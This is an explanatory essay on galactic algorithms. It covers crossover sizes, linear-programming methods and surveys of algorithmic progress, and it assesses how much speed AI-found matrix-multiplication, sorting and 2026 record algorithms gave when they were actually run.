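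AKS has since lost its theoretical distinction as well. A version of Miller–Rabin without randomness works if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the necessary part of that hypothesis with the company's AI in November 2026. This version isn't practical either, because a 2,048-bit number would need about 4 million checks instead of the 40 used in the randomized version.

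The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Finding an exact answer can take a very long time. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch et al., 2026) cites a case with 85,900 stops that took 136 years of processor time. In 1976, Nicos Christofides found a much faster method that guarantees a trip at most 50 percent longer than the shortest one, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

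In 2020, Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan made the first improvement to that guarantee in 44 years. The improvement they could prove was 10⁻³⁶ of the length of the shortest trip. If that trip were as long as the observable universe is wide, this would be about a nanometer. Their method isn't faster than Christofides', and programs with no guarantee usually find trips that are much less than 50 percent longer than the shortest. Theorists still cared about the result because it showed that a guarantee below 50 percent was possible.

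Researchers rarely estimate a crossover size from a working program, but Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, did so for a recent record. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. If each point has only a few connections, it takes about c₁ × n × log₂n steps, where n is the number of points and c₁ is its constant factor. In 2025, Ran Duan and colleagues published an algorithm that takes about c₂ × n × (log₂n)^(2/3) steps. Dividing one formula by the other shows that the new algorithm wins when

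log₂n > (c₂/c₁)³.

If the new constant is twice the old one, the crossover size is 2⁸, or 256 points. If it is three times as large, the crossover size is 2²⁷, or about 134 million points. If it is five times as large, the crossover size is 2¹²⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷ points.

Castro and colleagues wrote both algorithms in C++ and ran them on random networks, grids and US road maps. Dijkstra's algorithm was usually three to four times as fast. On the largest random networks, with about 34 million points, it took 22 seconds and the new algorithm took 84 seconds. Castro and colleagues estimate that the crossover size, above which the new algorithm would be faster, is far above 10⁶⁷ points, while the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Better programming could change that estimate a great deal. The logarithm of the crossover size is proportional to the cube of the ratio between the algorithms' constant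 factors, so halving that ratio would reduce a crossover size of 10⁶⁷ points to about 240 million.

### An idea that waited for faster chips

Phones and disk drives use error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that every noisy channel has a maximum rate for reliable communication, and that a simple code can approach it. The sender assigns a long random string of bits to every possible message, and the receiver looks for the string closest to the one that arrived. Decoding a 1,000-bit message this way would mean comparing about 10³⁰¹ strings, so nobody could use the code, but Shannon's proof gave engineers a rate to aim for.

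Robert Gallager came close to that target in his doctoral thesis at MIT in 1960. His low-density parity-check codes use many rules, each requiring a particular set of a few bits to contain an even number of ones. The receiver starts with an estimate of how likely each bit is to be a one. It then revises the estimate for each bit using the other bits that share a rule with it, and repeats this until all the rules hold. The work per round grows only in proportion to the length of the message, but many rounds of arithmetic on every bit were too slow on the hardware of the time, and engineers largely ignored the codes.

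In 1993, another group introduced turbo codes, which use similar repeated decoding and outperformed every code then in use. Researchers rediscovered Gallager's codes in 1996, and companies adopted them partly because turbo codes were patented. Wi-Fi and 5G phones now use Gallager's codes.

Faster hardware helped Gallager's codes because they could correct more errors than their rivals, and once chips could do the arithmetic quickly, that advantage justified the computation. An algorithm whose only advantage is speed gets much less help from faster chips, since the old algorithm runs on the same chips. It needs larger inputs or a favorable change in the relative speeds of different operations, and for Strassen's algorithm those speeds have mostly changed unfavorably.

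### Three ways to solve a linear program

A linear program is a problem such as choosing how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most profit with limited labor and materials. Each unit of a product adds a fixed amount to the profit and uses a fixed amount of each resource. With two products, the possible plans form a polygon, and one of its corners is always a best plan. With a thousand products, the plans form a shape in a thousand dimensions, and one of its corners is still a best plan.

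George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and moves along an edge to a better one until no neighboring corner is better. Jack Edmonds had proposed calling an algorithm "good" if its running time stays within a reasonable bound on every possible input, and later theorists settled on polynomial time as the standard. But in 1965, as Recht recounts in *Galactus the Devourer* (2026), Edmonds worried that a rigid rule would hold back useful algorithms that didn't satisfy it, and he gave the simplex method as an open case.

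His worry was justified. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed distorted cubes on which the simplex method visits every corner. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so a problem with 50 variables could take more than 10¹⁵ moves. But on real problems, the number of moves is usually a few times the number of constraints. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) still describes the method as exponential in the worst case but better in practice.

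Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. The method starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain the answer. It tests the center, discards a half that can't contain the answer, and wraps a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. In a thousand dimensions, each step shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by only about 0.05 percent. Making the ellipsoid ten times narrower in every direction, which adds one decimal digit of accuracy, takes about 4.6 million steps. The shrinkage per step is the same for easy and hard problems, so the method is slow even on ordinary ones. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) notes that no version has performed satisfactorily in practice, despite serious attempts.

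Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method, published in 1984, runs in polynomial time even in the worst case and is also fast in practice. It moves through the inside of the shape instead of along its edges. Each step requires solving a large system of equations, which takes far more computation than one simplex move, but a few dozen steps are usually enough even for very large problems. Commercial solvers now offer both interior-point and simplex methods. Someone who chose between the simplex and ellipsoid methods by worst case alone would have picked the ellipsoid method and ended up with a much slower program.

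### Progress on 113 textbook problems

We can't tell from famous cases how often a better algorithm on paper makes programs faster, because people remember the extremes. Sherry and Thompson collected the problems that 57 textbooks treated as important and searched more than 1,137 research papers for algorithms that solve them exactly. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with input size. They found 163 improvements, an average of 1.44 per problem.

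To turn a better growth rate into a yearly rate of progress, they chose an input size, divided the old number of steps by the new one, and spread the gain evenly over the years. Suppose that in 50 years a problem went from n² steps to n × log₂n steps. For a thousand items, the number of steps falls by a factor of 100, which is 9.6 percent a year. For a million items, it falls by a factor of 50,000, or 24 percent a year. The results therefore depend heavily on the input size:

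| Input size | Problems that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the problems saw little or no progress at any of these sizes. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, mostly because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one. For the median problem, algorithms improved faster than hardware only at input sizes of about a trillion.

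These figures would mean little if newer algorithms usually had much larger constant factors. Sherry and Thompson calculated the number of steps, including constants, for the first and last algorithms on 65 percent of the problems. The gains were nearly the same with and without the constants, so huge constants seem to be uncommon for textbook problems. They acknowledge that constants may be a bigger problem in the other 35 percent, because complicated algorithms have steps that are harder to count and are more likely to have large constants. Their main example is the family of matrix multiplication algorithms that began with Coppersmith and Winograd's in 1990, which as far as they know nobody has implemented.

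Comparing a problem's first algorithm with its latest also doesn't show whether the latest is usable. If a practical algorithm brought a millionfold gain in 1975 and a galactic one added a little more in 2015, the comparison would still show a huge gain. Step counts also leave out the time a chip spends moving data. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up survey of 118 problems, found that nearly 80 percent had seen no improvement in how memory use grows with input size. For 17 percent, programmers have to choose between the algorithm that takes the fewest steps and one that needs less memory.

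Sherry and Thompson didn't count how many of the 163 improvements are galactic. An anonymous reader of Lipton's post guessed that 95 percent of the algorithms at the two leading theory conferences are galactic, and 75 percent of those at a conference devoted to algorithms. That guess may be consistent with the survey, because most conference papers never lead to a textbook algorithm.

According to Rome and colleagues, earlier work on the same set of problems found that 64 percent already have an algorithm with the best possible growth rate. Further gains on those problems must come from smaller constant factors, running steps in parallel or accepting approximate answers. Li and colleagues found that approximation has brought significant gains on only about a fifth of the problems, although some of those gains are enormous.

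### Speedups on real problems

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) defined progress as better performance from the same amount of hardware. The six domains were chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring, some kinds of machine learning, mixed-integer programming, and satisfiability (SAT) solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and most came in small steps.

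A later experiment with SAT solvers, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarizes, had a similar result. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on a computer from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on a computer from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of software improvements helped about as much as twenty years of hardware improvements.

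The largest measured gains are in optimization. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes the mathematician Martin Grötschel on a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports gains for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some quantities must be whole numbers. On 1,892 of these problems, commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. That comes to a factor of about 680,000. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate of 780,000 for 1991 to 2015, probably for much of the same software.

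These three gains work out to about 104, 90 and 76 percent a year, compared with 15 percent for Sherry and Thompson's median problem at a million items. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts as an improvement. Mixed-integer programming had an exponential worst case in both 1991 and 2015. Sherry and Thompson don't count a move from one exponential algorithm to another as an improvement, because large worst-case inputs remain impossible to solve. By that rule, a 780,000-fold speedup on customers' real problems would not count either.

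Airlines and manufacturers pay for faster optimization, so companies that make linear and mixed-integer solvers have had a reason to keep improving their programs and to time every new version. Few textbook problems get that much attention, and for many of them the growth rate of the running time can't improve any further. The solvers are therefore a good example of what steady, measured work can achieve, but a poor guide to algorithms in general.

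Even solvers may be improving more slowly now. The 780,000-fold software gain and a hardware gain of about 570,000-fold multiply to a combined speedup of about 450 billion times, or roughly a tripling every year. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a combined speedup of between a thousand and a million times since the early 2000s, which is at most about a doubling every year. The tests used different problems, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

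Theory also contributed to these gains, sometimes after a long delay. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that rules out fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory published a general way to generate them in 1958, but for decades most developers considered his cuts useless in practice. In the late 1990s, a new version of the commercial solver CPLEX implemented them afresh, along with other cutting planes and supporting features, and ran almost ten times as fast as the previous version. Bob Bixby, one of CPLEX's creators, labeled that jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog" in a chart.

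## What did AI-found multiplication and sorting routines gain when they were run?

From 2022 to 2025, AI systems found better versions of several small routines that computers run constantly. When people timed them, the speed gains ranged from nothing to about 70 percent. The most famous, a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, was slower than ordinary code in a graphics engine. The largest gain was in sorting very short lists, but it fell to under 2 percent on long ones.

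### AlphaTensor's game

Every multiplication scheme, like Strassen's algorithm, multiplies weighted sums of entries from the two matrices. The hard part of finding a new scheme is choosing weights that make every unwanted term cancel.

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a single-player game, which their system AlphaTensor learned to play. The board is a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers. For 2-by-2 matrices it measures 4 by 4 by 4, with one dimension for the entries of the first matrix, one for the entries of the second and one for the entries of the answer. It has a 1 in the eight positions where the product of two input entries is added into an entry of the answer, and a 0 everywhere else.

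In each move, the player picks three lists of weights, one for each dimension of the array, multiplies them together to get a new array of the same size, and subtracts it from the board. Each move stands for one multiplication, and the aim is to reduce the board to zeros in as few moves as possible. The school method needs eight moves and Strassen's algorithm seven.

For most interesting sizes, the player has more than a trillion possible moves each turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. AlphaTensor uses a neural network to suggest moves and a tree search to look ahead. Few good solutions existed to train it on, so Fawzi and colleagues chose random moves and added up the arrays, which gave them 5 million boards with known solutions. Training took about a week, with 1,600 of Google's AI chips playing games.

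AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for two levels of Strassen's algorithm. It only works in binary arithmetic, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. The scheme relies on terms that appear twice cancelling out. In ordinary arithmetic they double instead, so it gives wrong answers for the numbers AI models use. With ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor only matched the 49, but it did reduce the count for some other sizes, such as from 80 to 76 for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix.

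### Adding running time to the reward

In a separate experiment, Fawzi and colleagues also rewarded AlphaTensor for speed. It had to multiply matrices with 8,192 rows by cutting each into 16 blocks and using an existing library to compute the block products. Whenever AlphaTensor completed a correct scheme, the system compiled it, timed it on a chip and subtracted the running time from the score. One search used an Nvidia V100 and another used Google's TPU v2.

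The resulting schemes used 49 multiplications, the same number as two levels of Strassen's algorithm, and more additions. They still ran faster, because the compiler could merge their additions into fewer separate operations. A search that counted only multiplications would have ranked these schemes equal to Strassen's, and one that also counted additions would have rejected them. A scheme tuned for one of the two chips did less well on the other.

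Google DeepMind reported a gain of 10 to 20 percent over the standard method on the same hardware. A method that uses 49 multiplications can gain at most 30.6 percent, so the reported gain was about one third to two thirds of the maximum.

### Ordinary search kept up

Three days after AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of Johannes Kepler University Linz improved one of its records without a neural network. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* (2022), their program started from AlphaTensor's scheme for 5-by-5 binary matrices and cut it from 96 multiplications to 95 within seconds. They then started from scratch on 4-by-4 matrices and, after a week of computing, found a 47-multiplication scheme different from AlphaTensor's. They hadn't tried that size before because they thought nobody could beat 49, so AlphaTensor's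 result helped them mainly by showing that it was possible.

Flip-graph search makes small changes to a scheme that already works. If the scheme computes x × y and x × z, which share the factor x, the program can replace x × y with x × (y + z) and then subtract x × z wherever x × y was used. This "flip" keeps the scheme correct and the number of products the same. After many random flips, two products sometimes become similar enough to merge into one, which saves a multiplication.

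Flip-graph search needs little hardware. Perminov (2025), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs*, ran it on two inexpensive consumer graphics cards for one to three days at a time. He set records for three matrix shapes, including 268 multiplications instead of 270 for a 6-by-7 matrix times a 7-by-9 matrix. All his schemes use only the weights −1, 0 and 1, so a program never has to multiply by a weight.

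### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

In 2025, AlphaEvolve, the search system that rewrites programs, set records for 14 matrix shapes. Novikov and colleagues had it improve a program that searches for multiplication schemes. One scheme this program found multiplies 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications.

The scheme also works for real matrices, but some of its weights contain i, so it turns real blocks into complex ones. Multiplying two complex blocks takes at least three real multiplications instead of one, so a single such product adds more multiplications than the one the scheme saves.

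Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers a month later. They used the identity (UAV)(V⁻¹BW) = U(AB)W, which holds for any invertible matrices U, V and W. Rewriting a scheme this way changes its weights but not its number of products, and they found a choice of U, V and W that removes every i. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, gave a general test for whether such a choice exists. They also proved that no rewriting of this kind can give AlphaEvolve's scheme only whole-number weights.

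Fractions may be avoidable for a slightly larger problem. Perminov found a way to multiply a 4-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-8 one with 96 multiplications, using only the weights −1, 0 and 1. A 4-by-8 matrix is two 4-by-4 matrices side by side, so this averages 48 multiplications per 4-by-4 product. For a single pair of 4-by-4 matrices, his best result with those weights was 49.

### What is one multiplication worth?

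Going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves 2 percent. A program that applies the scheme recursively saves another 2 percent of the remaining multiplications at every level, and each level makes the blocks four times smaller. After k levels, the number of multiplications is (48/49)^k times the number Strassen's algorithm needs:

| Rows in each matrix | Levels | Multiplications saved compared with Strassen |
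|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 64 | 3 | 6.0% |
| 4,096 | 6 | 11.6% |
| 1,048,576 | 10 | 18.6% |

Halving the number of multiplications would take 34 levels, or a matrix with about 3 × 10²⁰ rows.

Practical programs can't achieve even the savings in the table, because they stop after one to three levels of Strassen's algorithm. One level of a 4-by-4 scheme divides the matrix as finely as two levels of Strassen's, so a practical program would normally use the new scheme only once and save at most 2 percent.

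The additions can easily cancel that out. In the version by Dumas and colleagues, the 48 block products need 289 additions and 26 multiplications by simple constants such as 2 or 1/4. Two levels of Strassen's algorithm need the equivalent of 198 additions of blocks that size. An addition moves three blocks to or from memory, and a multiplication by a constant moves two, so if the program does each step separately, the new scheme moves 325 more blocks. For blocks with b rows, the single multiplication saved takes 2b³ operations. If F is the chip's arithmetic speed and β is how many numbers it can move per second, the new scheme is faster when

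2b³/F > 325b²/β, or b > 162.5 × F/β.

On the Nvidia H20, which suits Strassen's algorithm unusually well, F/β is 74 for 16-bit numbers. The blocks would need about 12,000 rows and the whole matrix about 48,000. A kernel that formed the sums on the chip would move much less data and could be worthwhile at smaller sizes, but the saving still couldn't exceed 2 percent.

The scheme may turn out to be more useful for its accuracy. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) chose U, V and W to reduce rounding errors. On random matrices, their version was almost always more accurate than the other fast schemes they tested, including Strassen's. But Strassen's algorithm still has a slightly better guarantee on the usual theoretical measure, which compares the largest error with the largest entries of the inputs.

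### Was it the first improvement in 56 years?

Novikov and colleagues call their scheme "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting." The last three words matter, because Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968, a year before Strassen's, that also multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications. It uses the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

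The left side is part of one entry of the answer and normally takes two multiplications. The right side takes three, but a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, so a program can calculate each once and reuse it. The 16 entries then need two new multiplications each, or 32 in all, plus eight for the rows and eight for the columns.

Abraham Waksman reduced the number of multiplications to 46 in 1970. His method involves some divisions by 2, which *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (Rosowski, 2019) avoids with the same number of multiplications.

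These methods don't work on blocks, because multiplying out the right side of Winograd's identity gives b₂a₂, which equals a₂b₂ for numbers but usually not for matrices. So they can't be applied recursively, as Strassen's algorithm can, and a 4-by-4 method that works only on single numbers has few uses. Rosowski found related methods that can be applied recursively, but they take 58 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices. In *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a discussion on the Julia programming language forum, one participant quotes a footnote in which Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but can't be used recursively.

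AlphaEvolve's scheme wasn't the first to beat Strassen's algorithm in this setting, an objection the footnote doesn't address. Igor Kaporin published a 48-multiplication scheme for complex matrices in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's. His scheme works on matrices divided into blocks, and he found it with a conventional numerical method. Moran and colleagues proved that Kaporin's scheme can't be rewritten without complex numbers, so AlphaEvolve's is different and more useful.

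### Running it on 4-by-4 matrices

In a test with Babylon.js, an engine for 3D graphics in web browsers, the ordinary routine for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices was faster than the new scheme. Graphics programs were an obvious place to try the scheme because they multiply these matrices constantly. A single 4-by-4 matrix can describe how to rotate, resize and move an object in three dimensions.

The scheme had almost no chance in that test. It saves time only if multiplications take much longer than additions, which is true of large blocks but not of single numbers on a modern processor. For two 4-by-4 matrices of real numbers, the school method needs far fewer operations in total:

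| Method | Multiplications of entries | Additions and multiplications by constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | 48 | 112 |
| Strassen, two levels | 49 | 198 | 247 |
| 48-multiplication scheme without complex numbers | 48 | 315 | 363 |

The scheme doesn't save multiplications when the matrix entries are single numbers, because multiplying by a constant can then take as long as multiplying two entries. Counting the 26 multiplications by constants raises the total from 48 to 74. A participant in *New 4x4 algorithm found* made a similar calculation for AlphaEvolve's original complex version and got 64 multiplications at best, the same as the school method.

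The school method also suits the hardware. Many processors can multiply four pairs of numbers and add the results to four running totals in one instruction, so 16 such instructions can compute the whole product. The sums in the 48-multiplication scheme follow a much less regular pattern, which is harder to fit into these instructions.

The Babylon.js test therefore doesn't show how the scheme performs on large blocks, which Strassen-type schemes are meant for. The arithmetic in the previous sections suggests a gain of at most 2 percent over Strassen's algorithm.

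### AlphaDev and sorting

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for better sorting routines by playing a game in which each move adds one machine instruction to a program. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues described it in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). The program had to sort test lists correctly, and the score also rewarded fewer instructions or a shorter running time, depending on the task.

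One discovery saved a single instruction when sorting three numbers A, B and C. At one point the program needs the smallest of the three. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the program only has to compare A with B.

DeepMind reported that the new routines were up to 70 percent faster on very short lists and about 1.7 percent faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. The gain is much smaller on long lists because a program sorts them by repeatedly splitting them, and uses the short routines only on the small pieces left at the end. Most of the time goes into the splitting, which AlphaDev didn't change.

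Saving one instruction out of about 18 can't explain a 70 percent gain either. The old library code used conditional jumps, where the processor predicts which instructions come next and loses time when it is wrong. The new code for numbers avoids most of these jumps. Avoiding them is a well-known technique and probably accounts for much of the gain.

The developers of LLVM's C++ library, one of the most widely used versions of the language's standard library, accepted the routines in 2022. Programs built with the library could then benefit without any change to their code, which makes AlphaDev's result the most clearly useful of the discoveries in this section. Within two months of the paper, however, the programmer Cassio Neri published a routine for sorting three numbers that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's, in a note called *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

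### Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose

The transpose of a matrix swaps its rows and columns. Statistics programs and some methods for training AI models often multiply a matrix by its own transpose. The product is symmetric, so a program needs to calculate only about half of its entries.

*XXᵗ Can Be Faster* (Rybin, Zhang and Luo, 2025) presents RXTX, a new scheme for this product. The system that found it used reinforcement learning to propose candidate products, then a conventional optimization program to pick the smallest set that could produce the answer. RXTX cuts the matrix into 16 blocks. It needs 26 ordinary block products and eight products of a block with its own transpose.

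RXTX multiplies a large matrix by its transpose with about 5 percent fewer multiplications than the best earlier method. Let r be the number of multiplications a method needs for this, divided by the number Strassen's algorithm needs for an ordinary product of the same size. RXTX uses eight products of a block with its transpose and 26 ordinary products, on blocks a quarter as wide as the matrix. An ordinary product of blocks that size takes 1/49 as many multiplications as the full product, so r = (8r + 26)/49, which gives r = 26/41, or about 0.634. The earlier method used four products of a block with its transpose and two ordinary ones, on blocks half as wide, so r = (4r + 2)/7, which gives r = 2/3, or about 0.667.

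On matrices with 6,144 rows, RXTX took an average of 2.52 seconds to multiply a matrix by its transpose, 9 percent less than the 2.78 seconds taken by the standard library's special routine for this product. If a program uses the scheme for one level and leaves the blocks to the library, the 26 ordinary products take 26/32 of the library's usual operations and the other eight take 8/64. The total is 93.75 percent, so the scheme saves only 6.25 percent of the operations, before counting its extra additions. The rest of the gain probably comes from the library, whose routine for ordinary products is often better tuned than its special routine.

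### Scoring on multiplications or on time

| Discovery | What the score measured | Result when run |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor, binary 4-by-4 scheme | Multiplications | Not usable with ordinary numbers |
| AlphaTensor, schemes for two chips | Multiplications and running time | 10 to 20% faster than the standard method |
| AlphaEvolve, 48-multiplication scheme | Multiplications | Slower than ordinary code in Babylon.js |
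| AlphaDev | Instructions or running time | Up to 70% faster on very short lists, 1.7% on long ones |
| RXTX | Multiplications | 9% less time than the library |

AlphaTensor offers the clearest comparison because the same system played the same game with two different scores. It set a new record when scored only on the number of multiplications, but AI models can't use the record-breaking scheme. With running time added to the score, it found schemes that broke no record for multiplications but ran faster than both the standard method and Strassen's algorithm.

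RXTX is the exception, because its search aimed to reduce the number of multiplications and still produced a faster program. It had two advantages over the 48-multiplication scheme: it replaced a routine that had received less attention than ordinary matrix multiplication, and it was tested on large matrices, where avoiding a block multiplication saves more time than some extra additions take.

A scheme found by counting multiplications also stays useful longer. AlphaTensor's timed schemes were tuned for Nvidia's V100 and Google's TPU v2, both introduced in 2017, and there is little reason to expect them to be the fastest on current chips. The schemes it found by counting are exact algebraic identities that remain correct on any hardware, so FalconGEMM could still use them four years later.

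## Can anyone use the record-breaking algorithms that AI found in 2026?

In 2026, AI systems improved the best known growth rates for several of the most studied problems in computing. Nobody appears to have used any of these algorithms to make a real program faster, and for most of them nobody seems to have published a crossover size. The table leaves out constant factors and arbitrarily small extra powers.

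| Problem | Growth rate at the start of 2026 | New growth rate | Input size where the new method starts to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, a logic problem with n variables | About 1.31ⁿ | Slower than cⁿ for every fixed c above 1 | Above 2^131071 variables and clauses |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | n log n | n × (log n)^0.998 | Unknown, but far beyond practical sizes |
| Multiplying two n-by-n matrices | n^2.371339 | n^2.25 | Unknown |
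| Fourier transform of N samples | N log N | N√(log N) | Unknown |
| Linear programming | Number of steps depends on the length of the numbers | Number of steps doesn't depend on it | Unknown |
| Breaking structured-lattice encryption with a quantum computer | Exponential in n | n^O(log n) | Above the sizes in use, which are 256 to 1,024 |

### A logic problem

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can each be true or false. Each clause involves at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every clause.

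Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ combinations. A method from 1985 needs only about 1.618ⁿ steps (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*), and later methods lowered the base to about 1.31. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that no method could lower the base all the way to 1, meaning that for some fixed δ above zero, every method would need at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest formulas.

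OpenAI refuted the hypothesis on October 26, 2026, with an algorithm that its AI found. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm with no human input, writing about 14 million tokens to do so.

Within a day, Shiva Kintali posted a simpler version of OpenAI's proof. For any ε above zero, his algorithm takes at most

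C × (n + m + 1)^c × 2^(εn) steps,

where m is the number of clauses, and C and c are constants that depend on ε. With 1,000 variables and ε = 0.1, the last factor is 2^100, compared with about 2^694 for the 1985 method. But the proof only needs C and c to be finite for each ε, and they can be so large that the smaller last factor makes no difference.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before the paper's algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The threshold is 2^(10^10) variables for the version in the main text and 2^131071 variables and clauses for a better version in an appendix. The second number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81.

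The new algorithm is slower in the worst case than the 1985 method on any formula that a computer could store. On a formula with 100 variables, it takes about 1.6 billion times as many steps.

The refutation could still help indirectly. Researchers had used the hypothesis and a stronger version of it to argue that many common algorithms were close to the best possible. For instance, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that if the stronger version held, no algorithm could use much fewer than n² steps to find the fewest edits that turn one string of n letters into another, a problem similar to comparing DNA sequences in biology. That argument no longer works, so there is more reason to look for a faster method, although the refutation doesn't provide one.

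### Multiplying whole numbers

OpenAI's variant of Harvey and van der Hoeven's O(n log n) method multiplies two n-digit numbers in n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2^−182, or about 1.6 × 10^−55.

For numbers with a trillion binary digits, log₂n is about 40. If both methods had a constant factor of 1, the old one would take about 40 trillion steps. The new one would save a fraction of 6 × 10^−55 of those steps, far less than a billionth of one step.

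Even so, Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls this a "gobsmackingly enormous improvement". Between 1971 and 2019, researchers removed only a factor of log log n, and most experts then thought n log n was the best possible. OpenAI's algorithm removes a small power of log n. Any such power eventually exceeds log log n, so in theory the new improvement is larger than all the progress between 1971 and 2019. Harvey considers the actual value of ε irrelevant.

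But the new step becomes the bigger one only for very long numbers. With ε = 2^−182, (log n)^ε doesn't overtake log log n until n is about 2^(2^(2^190)).

Others soon found larger values of ε. By October 12, six days after OpenAI released its paper, the website Big O Speedrun listed a version with ε = 0.0016. For trillion-digit numbers, that would save about 0.6 percent of the steps if the constant factors were equal. But the new algorithms build on Harvey and van der Hoeven's, whose constant factor is already far too large for practical use.

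### Where the huge constants come from

The programmer Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, works through OpenAI's multiplication algorithm step by step in *What AI math is like* (2026). He thinks most, but not all, of the recent AI-found algorithms are galactic.

Fast programs already multiply long numbers with the Fourier transform, which turns a list of digits into another list of the same length. The program transforms both numbers, multiplies the two new lists entry by entry, and transforms the result back. Most of the work is in the transforms, so OpenAI's algorithm tries to make those cheaper:

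1. It arranges the digits in a box with many dimensions, whose side lengths are different prime numbers. Fifteen digits, for example, fit in a 3-by-5 grid. Transforming along each dimension in turn gives the transform of the whole list.
2. The transform along each dimension includes steps called butterflies, which combine two numbers into two new ones. The algorithm lines these up so that it does butterflies in many dimensions at once.
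3. Butterflies in k dimensions at once amount to another standard calculation, a Walsh transform on 2^k numbers. This normally takes k rounds of work.
4. With many Walsh transforms to do, the algorithm adds and subtracts partly finished ones so that they can share some rounds.

The saving comes from the last step, but it is hard to get. In Buterin's simplest example, two transforms share enough work to save two rounds, but making them compatible takes two extra rounds, so nothing is gained. The method needs many dimensions and a very large batch of transforms to save even a little.

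A box with many dimensions requires extremely long numbers because each dimension needs a different prime. The product of the ten smallest primes is about 6.5 billion. The product of the twenty smallest is about 5.6 × 10^26, so a box with twenty dimensions would hold more digits than all the world's computers can store.

The AI's task was to improve a growth rate, so needing inputs this large didn't count against the solution.

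### The matrix multiplication exponent

Of these problems, matrix multiplication matters most for the cost of AI. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n^ω, up to arbitrarily small extra powers, where ω is called the matrix multiplication exponent.

Strassen's first bound on ω, about 2.807, came from a scheme with seven multiplications that fits on a page. In the 1980s he reached 2.479 with a less direct approach called the laser method, which *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) describes. The method starts from a calculation that takes few multiplications and contains several small matrix products mixed together. Combining many copies of it produces a huge calculation with many overlapping products, and setting some of the variables to zero leaves products that don't overlap. Better bounds generally require more copies,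 so the resulting schemes only work on enormous blocks.

The table shows how much each new bound would reduce the number of steps for matrices with 10,000 rows, if constant factors stayed the same.

| Date | Upper bound on ω | Reduction in steps from the bound above |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | |
| 1980s | 2.479 | 21 times |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 2.6 times |
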